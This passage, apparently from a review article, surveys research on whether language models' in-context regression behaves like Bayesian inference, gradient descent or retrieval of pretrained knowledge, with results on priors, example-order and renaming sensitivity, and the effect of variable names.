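In a third experiment, Akata and colleagues trained the models further on one-variable functions from the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8, changing only small sets of added weights. They used supervised fine-tuning, which made each token of the correct output more likely, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generated several answers to each prompt and training favoured those with the smallest errors.

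Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions closer to the Gaussian-process reference, but their effects on the likelihoods were less consistent. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the answers under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8, before and after 2,000 training steps.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
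|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that supervised training and reinforcement learning both shift the models' priors towards the training data, but that models tend to memorise with supervised training and generalise better with reinforcement learning. The higher likelihoods could also come from the models giving fewer wild answers, which would improve the fit to every kernel. The researchers give this explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers became more likely under all the kernels.

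A simple change of prior also does not easily explain the results for supervised training. If the model's prior had shifted toward smooth functions, its answers should look smooth even on rough data. Instead, its answers on rough data became less likely under the smooth kernel.

### Priors that change within a prompt

A prompt can also change what a model expects, without further training. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, several regression tasks in one prompt and measured whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. The prompt described five machines that each turn an input x into an output y, with five examples for each machine.

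In preliminary tests, GPT-3 strongly favoured increasing functions with positive values. The experiments therefore used decreasing lines with negative values, with slopes around −2 and intercepts close to −100. GPT-3's errors decreased both within each task and from one task to the next.

They then estimated GPT-3's prior before each task by asking for outputs at 20 evenly spaced inputs, with some randomness in the answers, and adding each answer to the prompt as if it were data. At first the answers formed increasing, positive functions. After two tasks the functions were decreasing and negative, and after three the intercepts had moved towards −100.

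A Bayesian learner that was unsure how the experimenter chose the lines would change in the same direction, but so would a cruder learner that reused the outputs earlier machines gave at similar inputs. Because the five machines were similar, this reuse would also produce decreasing, negative answers. A stronger test would vary how much the machines differ, because a Bayesian learner should rely less on the earlier ones when they differ more.

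On the first task, GPT-3 matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, but that baseline had a very unsuitable prior. The prior favored slopes and intercepts within a few units of zero, while the true intercepts were about −100. Given noiseless examples of y = −2x − 100 at x = 20, 40, 60 and 80, the baseline would estimate roughly y = −3x − 40, an error of 50 at x = 10. Ordinary least squares would recover the line exactly. Coda-Forno and colleagues also plotted a version that used the true distribution of the lines as its prior, which is the relevant Bayes-optimal reference, and treated it as an upper limit on performance.

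### From single answers to distributions

A single answer doesn't show how certain the model is. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) recovered a full predictive distribution from a model's token probabilities. For example, the probability that the output lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the probability of "1", times the probability of "." after "1", times the probability of "0" after "1.". They put an end marker after each number so that the probability of 12 would not include the probability of numbers such as 120.

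One study compared Mixtral 8×7B, an open language model, with a squared-exponential Gaussian process on 12 functions of one variable, including a line, a logarithm and several waves. Mixtral gave the true values a higher likelihood on ten of the functions, and its mean absolute error was equal or lower on eight. On the linear function, its error was 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the Gaussian process.

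These wins don't conflict with the optimality of Gaussian processes, because the 12 functions did not come from a Gaussian process. A prior that favours lines and logarithms has an advantage on these functions. The comparison with Akata and colleagues' task is useful because the experimenters know the distribution there, so no better-suited prior can exist.

Requeima and colleagues also showed that how an experimenter extracts an answer affects how accurate a model appears. Using Llama-2-7B on one of the new functions from *From Words to Numbers*, they took the median of many sampled answers and listed the examples in order of distance from the query. The average error was 0.84, compared with 3.14 for the original method, which used one answer and unsorted examples. The median of a distribution minimizes expected absolute error, so scoring a single sampled answer can understate the quality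 of the model's predictive distribution. The order of the examples, however, would not affect a Gaussian process's predictions.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, removed the inputs. They gave LLaMA-2 and other models up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn independently from a hidden distribution, and read off the predicted probability of every possible next number. LLaMA-2's predictions began almost uniform and moved towards the true distribution.

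They compared this path with two standard methods. A Bayesian histogram starts with one imaginary observation of each of the 100 values and then counts. After ten real numbers, a value that has appeared once gets a probability of 2/110, or 1.8%, and every unseen value gets 0.9%, even if its neighbours have appeared several times. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump over each observed number and averages the bumps. (This kind of kernel is the shape of the bump, not a covariance.)

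LLaMA-2 learned faster than the histogram, and its path ran between those of the two methods. This departs from one Bayesian model and its prior, but not from Bayesian prediction in general, because a Bayesian learner that expected neighbouring values to have similar probabilities would also learn faster than the histogram.

A version of kernel density estimation with adjustable bumps closely matched LLaMA-2's predictions. The bumps narrowed faster than the standard rule prescribes, and they had sharper peaks and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Liu and colleagues stress that this model has only two parameters, width and shape, but they refitted both at each number of examples, which makes a close match easier. The match is still somewhat informative, because the same procedure could not imitate the Bayesian histogram accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention heads might raise the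 probability of numbers similar to those already seen, but they did not identify such heads.

### Good predictions without Bayesian updating

All these comparisons measure how close a model's predictions come to a reference, which doesn't establish whether the model updates its beliefs as a Bayesian would. A learner that is certain a coin is fair will predict 50% heads after any number of flips. It updates correctly from an extreme prior, but it predicts badly if the coin is biased. Another learner might predict very well on average and still deviate from Bayesian updating, for example by giving slightly too much weight to the last flip.

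*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) directly tests whether models update as a Bayesian learner would, using a condition called the martingale property. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner that samples more data from its own predictions and updates on it must, on average, keep the same predictions.

For example, a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. After 6 heads in 8 flips, this is 0.7. If the learner then imagines one more flip, it imagines heads 70% of the time, which raises its prediction to 8/11, and tails 30% of the time, which lowers it to 7/11. The average of the new predictions is still 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. If the learner instead moved to 0.8 after imagined heads and 0.6 after imagined tails,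 the average would be 0.74, so it would have become more confident in heads without seeing any new data.

Falck and colleagues had language models generate such imaginary data for coin flips, Gaussian numbers and a text version of a medical diagnosis task. The models included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They checked whether the average of the generated values drifted, whether later values were related to earlier ones as they should be, and whether uncertainty fell at the right rate as real data increased.

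With 50 real coin flips and 25 imagined ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100 imagined flips. On numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the diagnosis task. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell too slowly.

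Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The evidence against exact Bayesian updating is good, but it is less clear whether the models update in an approximately Bayesian way. As they point out, small lapses accumulate when a model generates a long sequence. A model that departed from Bayesian prediction in 1% of steps would do so at least once in 63% of 100-step sequences. They mostly used short sequences for this reason, and the coin results look best on those.

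Passing the test would not prove much either, because predicting the observed frequency of heads, h/n, also satisfies the martingale property, and few people would call that Bayesian learning. The test is also relevant to the method of Coda-Forno and colleagues, who estimated GPT-3's prior by feeding its own answers back to it. If a model's predictions drift when it is given data it generated itself, the estimated prior partly reflects that drift.

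*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) adopts the same viewpoint and formalises the idea that a model which predicts one token at a time also defines a distribution over whole new examples and datasets.

### Wrong priors, wrong updates and small losses

Later studies of coin flips disagree about where the deviations come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a biased prior but then update largely in line with Bayes' rule. They attributed most of the remaining error to the prior. Flips in the prompt also influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

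*BayesBench* (2026) gives the model 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and compares its predictions with the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The wording of the task may contribute to this overconfidence. The task is to predict the next flip, but the benchmark treats the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, "heads" is the best guess on every flip, so a model trained to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it represents the bias correctly.

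Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply directly to the martingale results. They accept that language models break exact Bayesian rules, and measure how much this worsens prediction by the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data with the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Before calculating these figures, they mixed a uniform distribution, at 1% weight, into the models' probabilities to avoid extreme values.

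After so many flips, any reasonable method predicts a probability close to the observed frequency, so Chlon and colleagues look to small samples for evidence that the models are specifically Bayesian. In their linear regression test, the prompt is a bare list of inputs and outputs, and the model has to predict the next digit. They compare its predictions with two references. Bayesian linear regression widens its predicted distribution when the examples leave the weights uncertain, while the other reference treats the least-squares weights as exact and allows only for noise. Both predict the same average output, so a benchmark that compares single answers can't distinguish them.

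With four examples of a one-variable function, the 7-billion-parameter model's distribution was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian one and 1.43 bits from the least-squares one. It was closer to the Bayesian one in 95% of cases. With 16 examples, the distances were 0.47 and 0.63 bits. The model's uncertainty also correlated with the Bayesian uncertainty across queries, at 0.57 with four examples and 0.74 with 16.

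This is better evidence about the form of the predictions than low error alone, but 0.77 bits is still a large gap. Any model that spreads its probability widely when it has few examples will be closer to the wider of two references. The correlations make it less likely that this fully explains the result, because a model that was equally uncertain about every query would not be more uncertain about the queries that warrant it.

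Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Those with any of four common position encodings changed their predictions slightly when the flips were reordered, so they too departed from exact Bayesian prediction. The variance across orders was at most about 0.000001, compared with about 0.005 for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a similar prediction task. A small transformer with no position encoding gave the same prediction for every order, to within numerical precision.

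## Changing details of the prompt that should not matter

An experimenter can list the examples in reverse, swap two columns or rename the variables without changing the regression problem. If a model's answer changes, the model can't be using an algorithm whose answer would have stayed the same.

### How the algorithms respond

One-pass gradient descent updates the weights after each example, so its predictions depend on the order of the examples. Take the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 from before, with a step size of 0.2. After the first example, the weights are (0.4, 0). The prediction for the second example is then 0.4, which is 2.6 too low. The second update moves the weights to (0.92, 0.52), so the prediction at (0, 1) is 0.52. In the opposite order, the weights end at (0.88, 0.60) and the prediction is 0.60.

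| Algorithm | Examples reordered | Variables reordered | Variables renamed | Second input doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | same | same | same | same |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | same | same | same | 0.8 → 1.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | same, apart from ties | same | same | can change |
| One-pass gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 0.52 → 0.60 | same | same | 0.52 → 2.08 |

The last entry for least squares assumes there are enough examples to determine the weights. With fewer, the shortest weight vector that fits them depends on the units.

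One-pass gradient descent depends on the order of the examples, so order dependence in a model can be evidence about its algorithm as well as a defect. None of the four algorithms is sensitive to names or column order, so a model's sensitivity to these is not evidence that it uses any of them.

### Ten variables and a flat learning curve

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius ran the most thorough tests of this kind on regression prompts in *Robustness is Important*. Their function was a weighted sum of ten variables plus noise, with weights between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They drew the inputs from either a Gaussian or an exponential distribution. They gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 examples, with numbers written to 15 digits, and asked for the outputs at 1,000 new inputs. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

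| Method | Gaussian inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the outputs | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours, 4,000 examples | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linear regression, 4,000 examples | 0.079 | 0.079 |

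Linear regression had far more data than the prompted model, and its remaining error is almost entirely noise. The extra data explains little of the gap, because least squares would have an expected error of about 0.11 with only 20 Gaussian examples.

GPT-4o-mini did better than predicting the mean, but on Gaussian inputs it did not improve between 10 and 500 examples. A rule that ignores the examples and gives every variable a weight of one half would have an error of about 0.73, averaged over the possible weights. GPT-4o-mini's error of 0.93 is therefore no evidence that it had learned the individual weights.

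The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini predicted with an error of 0.12 without seeing any examples in its prompt, so the model can read ten long numbers and combine them in a direct answer once training has stored the rule in its weights. Without fine-tuning, the model seems to have failed at finding the rule from the examples in its prompt.

### Renaming, reordering and reformatting

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius then made five changes to the prompts. They renamed the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, shuffled the variables, reversed the examples, rewrote the sentences as JSON (a standard data format), and cut the numbers from 15 digits to 10. Their sensitivity measure is the change in mean absolute error, ignoring its direction, as a percentage of the original error:

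sensitivity = |new error − original error| / original error × 100%

They also tested Llama-3-8B, an open model, on shorter prompts. The table gives the sensitivities in percent.

| Change | GPT-4o-mini, Gaussian, 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Llama-3-8B, exponential, 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Order of examples | 34.0 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
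| Order of variables | 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| Format | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Number of digits | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

The largest change in error, 82%, came from renaming the variables for GPT-4o-mini with ten exponential examples. The measure doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, but a fall would have left an error of 0.16, which is implausibly low for ten examples of a ten-variable function. A rise would have given 1.59, the same error as always predicting the mean, so the new names appear to have eliminated the model's advantage over that baseline. Reversing the order of the same ten examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48.

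These percentages can also understate how much the answers change, because individual predictions can move a lot while the average error stays the same. In a second experiment, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius ran each unchanged prompt twice and compared how far each test input's prediction moved between the identical runs with how far it moved after a change. With the prompted GPT-4o-mini, every change moved the predictions significantly more than a rerun did, even shuffling the variables with 20 Gaussian examples, which altered the average error by less than 0.1%.

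Randomness in generating the answers therefore doesn't explain the effect. Llama-3-8B gave identical answers when rerun, so it had no such randomness. However, each setting used one set of examples and one altered version of the prompt, so the exact percentages might be quite different for another ten examples.

Telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order only partly offset the effect of reversing them. With ten exponential examples, it reduced the error after reversal from 1.48 to 1.26, still well above the 0.87 for the original order. With 500 examples, it slightly increased the error.

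TabPFN, the transformer trained on synthetic tables, was given the same kinds of tests for comparison, with results averaged over 100 datasets. With ten exponential examples, reversing the examples changed its error by 0.8% and shuffling the variables changed it by 2.8%. Its learning curve was also very different from GPT-4o-mini's. Its error started higher, at 1.05 with 10 examples, but fell to 0.70 with 20 and 0.10 with 500.

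Liu, Yang and Adomavicius conclude that language models lack basic competence at fitting data, and compare them to a calculator whose sum depends on the order of the numbers. They apply the same standard to TabPFN. This standard seems too strict for judging what a network has learned, because a network can approximate least squares closely and still change its answers by 1% when the examples are reordered.

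### Attention to the first and last examples

To look for a cause, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius measured how much attention Llama-3-8B's output tokens gave to each example. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, as did the names and values at the beginning and end of each example. When they shuffled the variables, the same positions still received more attention, so the pattern depends on position and not on the data.

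This could explain why moving an example changes the answer, but attention scores don't show how much each example affects the prediction. Models often attend strongly to the first tokens of a text even when those tokens carry no useful information. A more direct test would be to slightly change the output of the example at each position, one at a time, and measure how far the prediction moves. Under one-pass gradient descent, later examples should generally have more influence, because their updates partly overwrite the earlier ones. If the first example also had a large influence, the model's behavior would not fit one-pass gradient descent.

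### Why the errors were larger than in earlier benchmarks

GPT-4o-mini's results look surprisingly poor next to those of Claude 3 Opus, which came close to least squares on the easiest linear tasks of Vacareanu and colleagues. However, the GPT-4o-mini study uses smaller models, all ten of its variables matter, and its numbers have 15 digits instead of two decimals.

The easiest explanation to check is that the numbers are too long. Cutting them to 10 digits changed GPT-4o-mini's error by at most 6% on Gaussian inputs, but 10 digits is still long. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested a wider range of lengths on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it tables of numbers with class labels and asked it to label new rows without using tools. Its accuracy was the same with one, four and eight decimal places.

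Further tests ruled out three other explanations. Moving the classes further apart helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less than it helped standard methods, and asking for fewer labels at a time made no difference. The model could also find a column in the text, since it copied the correct answers almost perfectly when the table included them as one of up to 60 columns.

The number of variables did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 31 datasets with varying numbers of random linear combinations of those columns. Of nine methods, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

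Another experiment started with two-dimensional data and expanded it to as many as 64 columns, all of them combinations of the original two. This also tests invariance, because the extra columns contain no new information and least squares makes the same predictions with or without them. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped quickly, while the accuracy of the standard methods stayed level or improved.

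These results make the number of variables the best-supported explanation for GPT-4o-mini's large errors, and they are consistent with Claude 3 Opus's lower rank on linear tasks with more relevant variables. But they come from classification, where the model also had to label many rows in one answer. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius also varied the number of variables in their regression task, but report only that performance stayed reasonable. They did not test a larger model on the same prompts, so the effect of model size is unknown.

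The same study gives some idea of what Claude Opus 4.6 does when it succeeds. On two-dimensional tasks, its labels matched those of nearest-neighbour methods and short-length-scale Gaussian processes at 91–92% of grid points. In higher dimensions, the closest of 252 standard methods matched only 64.8% of its labels. Adding random errors to those methods, at a rate that depended on the dimension, hardly improved the match. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not identify the mechanism.

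### Order effects in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full set of changes on a 2026 model with synthetic regression data, and related evidence is mixed. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which used prompts for text classification or linear regression, the spread in loss across different orders of the same examples was about 11% of the average loss. The paper treats this effect as minor, though it would be large for least squares, whose fit does not depend on the order of the examples.

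The effect of example order seems to depend on the kind of task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put the same examples in five random orders and found that the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters varied little on classification tasks. On reasoning tasks, where the examples include written solutions, the accuracy of a similar-sized Qwen3 model varied more across orders as the number of examples grew.

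Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for the row and column orders that most hurt language models' answers to questions about tables. They used only questions whose correct answers did not depend on the order. Random shuffling sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and an automated search found orders that caused many more errors. Closed commercial models were also vulnerable. Like regression, answering questions about a table starts with reading values from rows and columns.

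All these tests are hard to interpret because a model has to read the numbers before it can apply any algorithm to them, and a change of name or format might disturb only the reading. The early GPT-3 tests, where accuracy fell when letters replaced digits, fit this explanation. A model could have a sound regression procedure and still fail an invariance test because the procedure receives slightly different numbers each time.

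### Toy learners can depend on order too

Order dependence alone doesn't distinguish language models from toy learners. Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how this restriction affects von Oswald and colleagues' linear-attention construction, in which each layer performs a gradient step.

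With full attention, every example can use all the others, and the predictions approach least squares as the number of layers grows. With causal attention, the first example can only use itself, the second can use the first two, and so on. Ding and colleagues prove that the predictions then approach those of a one-pass rule:

new w = w + (y − w·x) x / ‖x‖²

Each update changes the weights just enough to fit the newest example exactly. In the worked example, this gives 0.5 at the query (0, 1) in the original order and 1.5 in the reverse order, while least squares gives 1 in both. Adding more layers doesn't remove the difference, because the layers converge to the one-pass rule.

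They confirmed this with 16 variables and 40 noiseless examples. With full attention, the squared error kept falling from layer to layer, but with causal attention it stayed above 0.1. Even with unlimited layers, the causal version needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01.

The theorem describes one particular choice of weights, and training can find better ones. When Ding and colleagues trained ordinary 24-layer transformers on the same kind of task, the squared error was 0.016 with causal attention and 0.0025 with full attention. Always answering zero would give an error of about 5.3, so both models learned the task well. Even under causal attention, the final position can use every example, so a trained model could use a method that depends much less on order.

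Order effects can also be very small in other toy learners. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a transformer with causal attention on logistic regression, giving it several earlier datasets before the one it had to predict. Reordering those datasets changed its predicted distribution by an average of 0.0002 in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distance from the ideal prediction was 0.005. Chlon and colleagues' small transformers were similarly stable on coin flips. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) compared two versions of a small transformer on one-variable regression and found that the version less sensitive to order also predicted better.

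Causal attention therefore makes order dependence possible but does not explain why it is so large in GPT-4o-mini.

### Does order dependence point to one-pass gradient descent?

Shen and colleagues use example order as a formal test of whether a model is equivalent to some algorithm. If it is, reordering the examples must change the model's answers and the algorithm's answers by the same amount. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than those of the same model after fine-tuning on the eight examples, whether they used plain gradient descent or either of two variants that can depend on order.

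Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that applying the updates one example at a time easily removes the mismatch with plain gradient descent. This answers the objection that gradient descent ignores order, but not the finding that LLaMA-7B was also more sensitive to order than the variants of gradient descent. The paper's more important point is that "gradient descent" can refer to two different things. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the theory of toy learners concerns updates to a small linear function represented inside the network, so a mismatch with fine-tuning is only weak evidence against that theory.

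The regression results allow a more direct check. For ten Gaussian variables, the one-pass rule from the causal-attention theorem removes on average a tenth of the remaining squared error in the weights with each example. On the task that Liu, Yang and Adomavicius used, its mean absolute error would be about 0.9 after 10 examples, 0.5 after 20 and 0.12 after 500. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.93, so it closely matched the rule at ten examples but then stopped improving. A different fixed step size would not reproduce this plateau, because any step large enough to reach 0.92 after ten examples would keep reducing the error.

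GPT-4o-mini's predictions also changed when the variables were renamed, although one-pass gradient descent ignores names. Order dependence is consistent with that algorithm, but the learning curve and the effect of renaming are evidence against this model using it. With a stronger model that does learn the task, an experimenter could reverse the order of the examples and compare the change in each prediction with the change that one-pass gradient descent would produce.

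## Separating pretrained knowledge from learning in the prompt

If a prompt lists used cars with their mileage and price, and a language model accurately predicts the price of another car, it may have worked out a rule from the examples, already known roughly what such cars cost, or both. The model's error doesn't show how much the examples and its pretrained knowledge each contributed. A toy learner, by contrast, can draw only on the functions from its training distribution, which its designers chose.

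### Memorised tables

The simplest kind of pretrained knowledge is the dataset itself. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) found that language models had seen many popular tables in pretraining. Sometimes a model could reproduce important statistics of a dataset but could not recite its rows. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 can generate all of the Iris dataset, and that contamination affects results mainly when column names or values are meaningful.

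A model may have been trained on a table even if it can't reproduce it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters correctly completed 182 of 250 rows of Iris, and a Llama model with 8 billion completed 5. Every model scored close to zero on Adult and Titanic, even though these datasets are also very common online. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) defines memorisation more broadly, to include text that only resembles the prompt statistically. Memorisation in this sense is much harder to rule out.

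### Real names, neutral labels and random outputs

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tried to separate knowledge from learning by changing what the prompt reveals. They used three real datasets: graduate admission chances of Indian students, annual medical costs in the United States, and prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B one to three input variables and tested them on 300 rows per dataset, under four conditions:

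- **Named features.** The prompt gives the real variable names and 10, 30 or 100 examples.
- **Anonymised features.** The examples are the same, but the labels are "Feature 1", "Output" and so on.
- **Random outputs.** The names are real, but random numbers replace the outputs in the examples.
- **No examples.** The prompt gives the names and the mean and standard deviation of the output.

Without examples, the models mostly did no better on admissions than a rule that always predicts the mean. With anonymised examples, they beat both that rule and their own answers without examples. Real names reduced the errors further, especially with 10 examples, but with 100 examples the models were about equally accurate with real or anonymised names. Random outputs gave the worst results, and 100 of them made the results worse than 10 did. The models must therefore have used the outputs in the prompt,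 because random outputs would not have made the results worse if the examples had served only to identify the topic.

To measure the benefit of names, Nafar and colleagues define a knowledge effect ratio:

(error without names − error with names) / error without names × 100%

If a car costs $40,000 and the model predicts $50,000 without names and $44,000 with them, the names remove $6,000 of the $10,000 error, so the ratio is 60%. The median ratio was near zero for admissions. For medical costs and car prices, it was highest with few examples.

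They conclude that in-context learning falls somewhere between retrieving knowledge and learning, and that more examples move a model towards learning. The accuracy figures are consistent with this but don't show that the model relies less on its knowledge when it has more examples. With 100 examples, the data may already contain most of the information the names would have provided.

Nafar and colleagues also suspect that the models recognised the numbers themselves. With anonymised features, how much each added variable improved the predictions did not match its importance in a random forest. This is weak evidence of contamination, since a model that combined the variables differently from a random forest would show the same mismatch. Nafar and colleagues point out that the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen, did not show this mismatch. But the three admissions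 variables are highly correlated, so adding a second or third could hardly have improved the predictions.

They extend this criticism to the synthetic benchmark of Vacareanu and colleagues, arguing that its new formulas are close to familiar ones. Their example is the wavy line, which they say is approximately straight. But ignoring the waves would leave an average error of about 5 on the benchmark's scale, and plain linear regression ranked far below Claude 3 Opus on the new functions. Knowing the straight line therefore could not have produced Claude's results.

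### Twenty datasets with and without names

*Variable names provide priors* repeats the comparison with newer models and data they are less likely to have memorised. It tests five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B) on 20 datasets from nine fields, with 4 to 30 input variables each. In the main experiments, the researchers switched extended reasoning off and asked for a single number.

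Six of the datasets appeared after the training cutoffs of all five models. Three contain June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services, which had published similar data for years. The other three contain laboratory measurements first released in July 2026. With 100 examples, the models' median R² on the six datasets ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the three best standard methods. Memorised rows can't explain these scores, at least for the laboratory data.

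The table gives the median R² across all 20 datasets. The language-model columns combine the five models.

| Examples | Language models, no names | Language models, names | TabPFN | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.422 | −0.335 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.015 | −0.113 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 | 0.037 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.657 | 0.386 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.509 |
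| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.532 |

With names but no examples, R² was still negative, so the predictions were not useful. Names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five examples and by 0.040 with 100. Without names, the models improved steadily with more examples but fell below TabPFN from 25 examples on.

The relative benefit of names shrinks far less with more examples than the R² figures suggest. R² can't rise above 1, so a model that already scores 0.825 has little room to improve. The same study reports the total absolute error as a percentage of the total size of the outputs. Names reduced this error by about a quarter with five examples, from 41.6% to 31.7%, and by about a fifth with 100, from 15.8% to 12.6%.

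Without names, the models also beat ridge regression, by a wide margin from 10 examples on. Ordinary least squares did about as badly as ridge regression with 100 examples and worse with fewer. The models are therefore too accurate to be doing a plain linear fit. Many of the relationships are presumably non-linear, so a toy learner trained only on linear functions would probably do badly here as well.

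### What makes a name useful

A feature's name can help by identifying the variable, suggesting the usual size of its values, or revealing the dataset's subject. The researchers separated these effects by changing the names or values in three ways. In the first, they kept the names but multiplied each column by its own undisclosed factor. In the second, they shuffled the names so that every one described the wrong column. In the third, they took all the names from a dataset in an unrelated field.

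| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² with five examples |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | −0.063 |

Most of the gain therefore depends on attaching the right name to the right column. The small gain remaining with shuffled names came almost entirely from the output's name, which was still correct. Similarly, when Nafar and colleagues replaced names with unrelated ones, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status", the results matched those for neutral labels. These effects are easier to interpret than GPT-4o-mini's reaction to a change from one neutral label to another, since that change carries no information about the variables.

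Extended reasoning added little accuracy in a rerun of the five-example prompts with a modest reasoning budget, 2,000 tokens for most models. Reasoning raised R² in 46 of the 100 model-dataset combinations without names and in 49 with names. The median change was slightly negative in both conditions, and the runs cost about seven times as much. With names, the predictions made with and without reasoning usually correlated at about 0.93.

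### Formulas with an open question

On real data, names and examples usually point to the same relationship, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model followed. The study therefore includes 25 tasks based on textbook formulas, in which the examples leave one question open and only the names can answer it. Kinetic energy, ½ × mass × speed², illustrates the design:

1. In every example, mass and speed have the same value. An input of (2, 2) gives 4, and (4, 4) gives 32.
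2. These examples don't show which input is squared, because ½ × mass² × speed would give the same outputs.
3. The query has unequal values, such as mass 2 and speed 3. Squaring the speed gives 9, and squaring the mass gives 6.
4. The experimenter then exchanges the two names and leaves all the numbers alone. A model that uses the names should change its answer from 9 to 6.

The 25 tasks use pairs of variables with the same unit, such as the width and depth of a beam, where depth has a much stronger effect on how far the beam bends. Kinetic energy is not among the tasks because the units of mass and speed would reveal which variable is which, even without names.

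The logarithm of kinetic energy is a linear function of the logarithms of mass and speed, with weights of 1 and 2. The examples determine only the sum of the weights, which is 3. Least squares therefore gives another answer to the open question: the shortest weight vector that fits the examples is (1.5, 1.5), which predicts 7.35 for the query. The same ambiguity arises in a linear task with fewer examples than variables.

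To measure which relationship a model followed, the researchers asked for predictions at each query and at the same query with its two values exchanged. For the true formula f and the model's predictions ŷ, the relation score is:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

For kinetic energy, the correct answers at (2, 3) and (3, 2) are 9 and 6. A model scores 1 if it predicts these values, 0.33 if it predicts 8 and 7, 0 if it predicts 7.35 both times, and −1 if it predicts 6 and 9.

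The median score was positive on all 25 tasks with the correct names and negative on all 25 when the names were exchanged. With neutral descriptions it was practically zero, which matches the least-squares answer and the score of any learner without a preference between the inputs.

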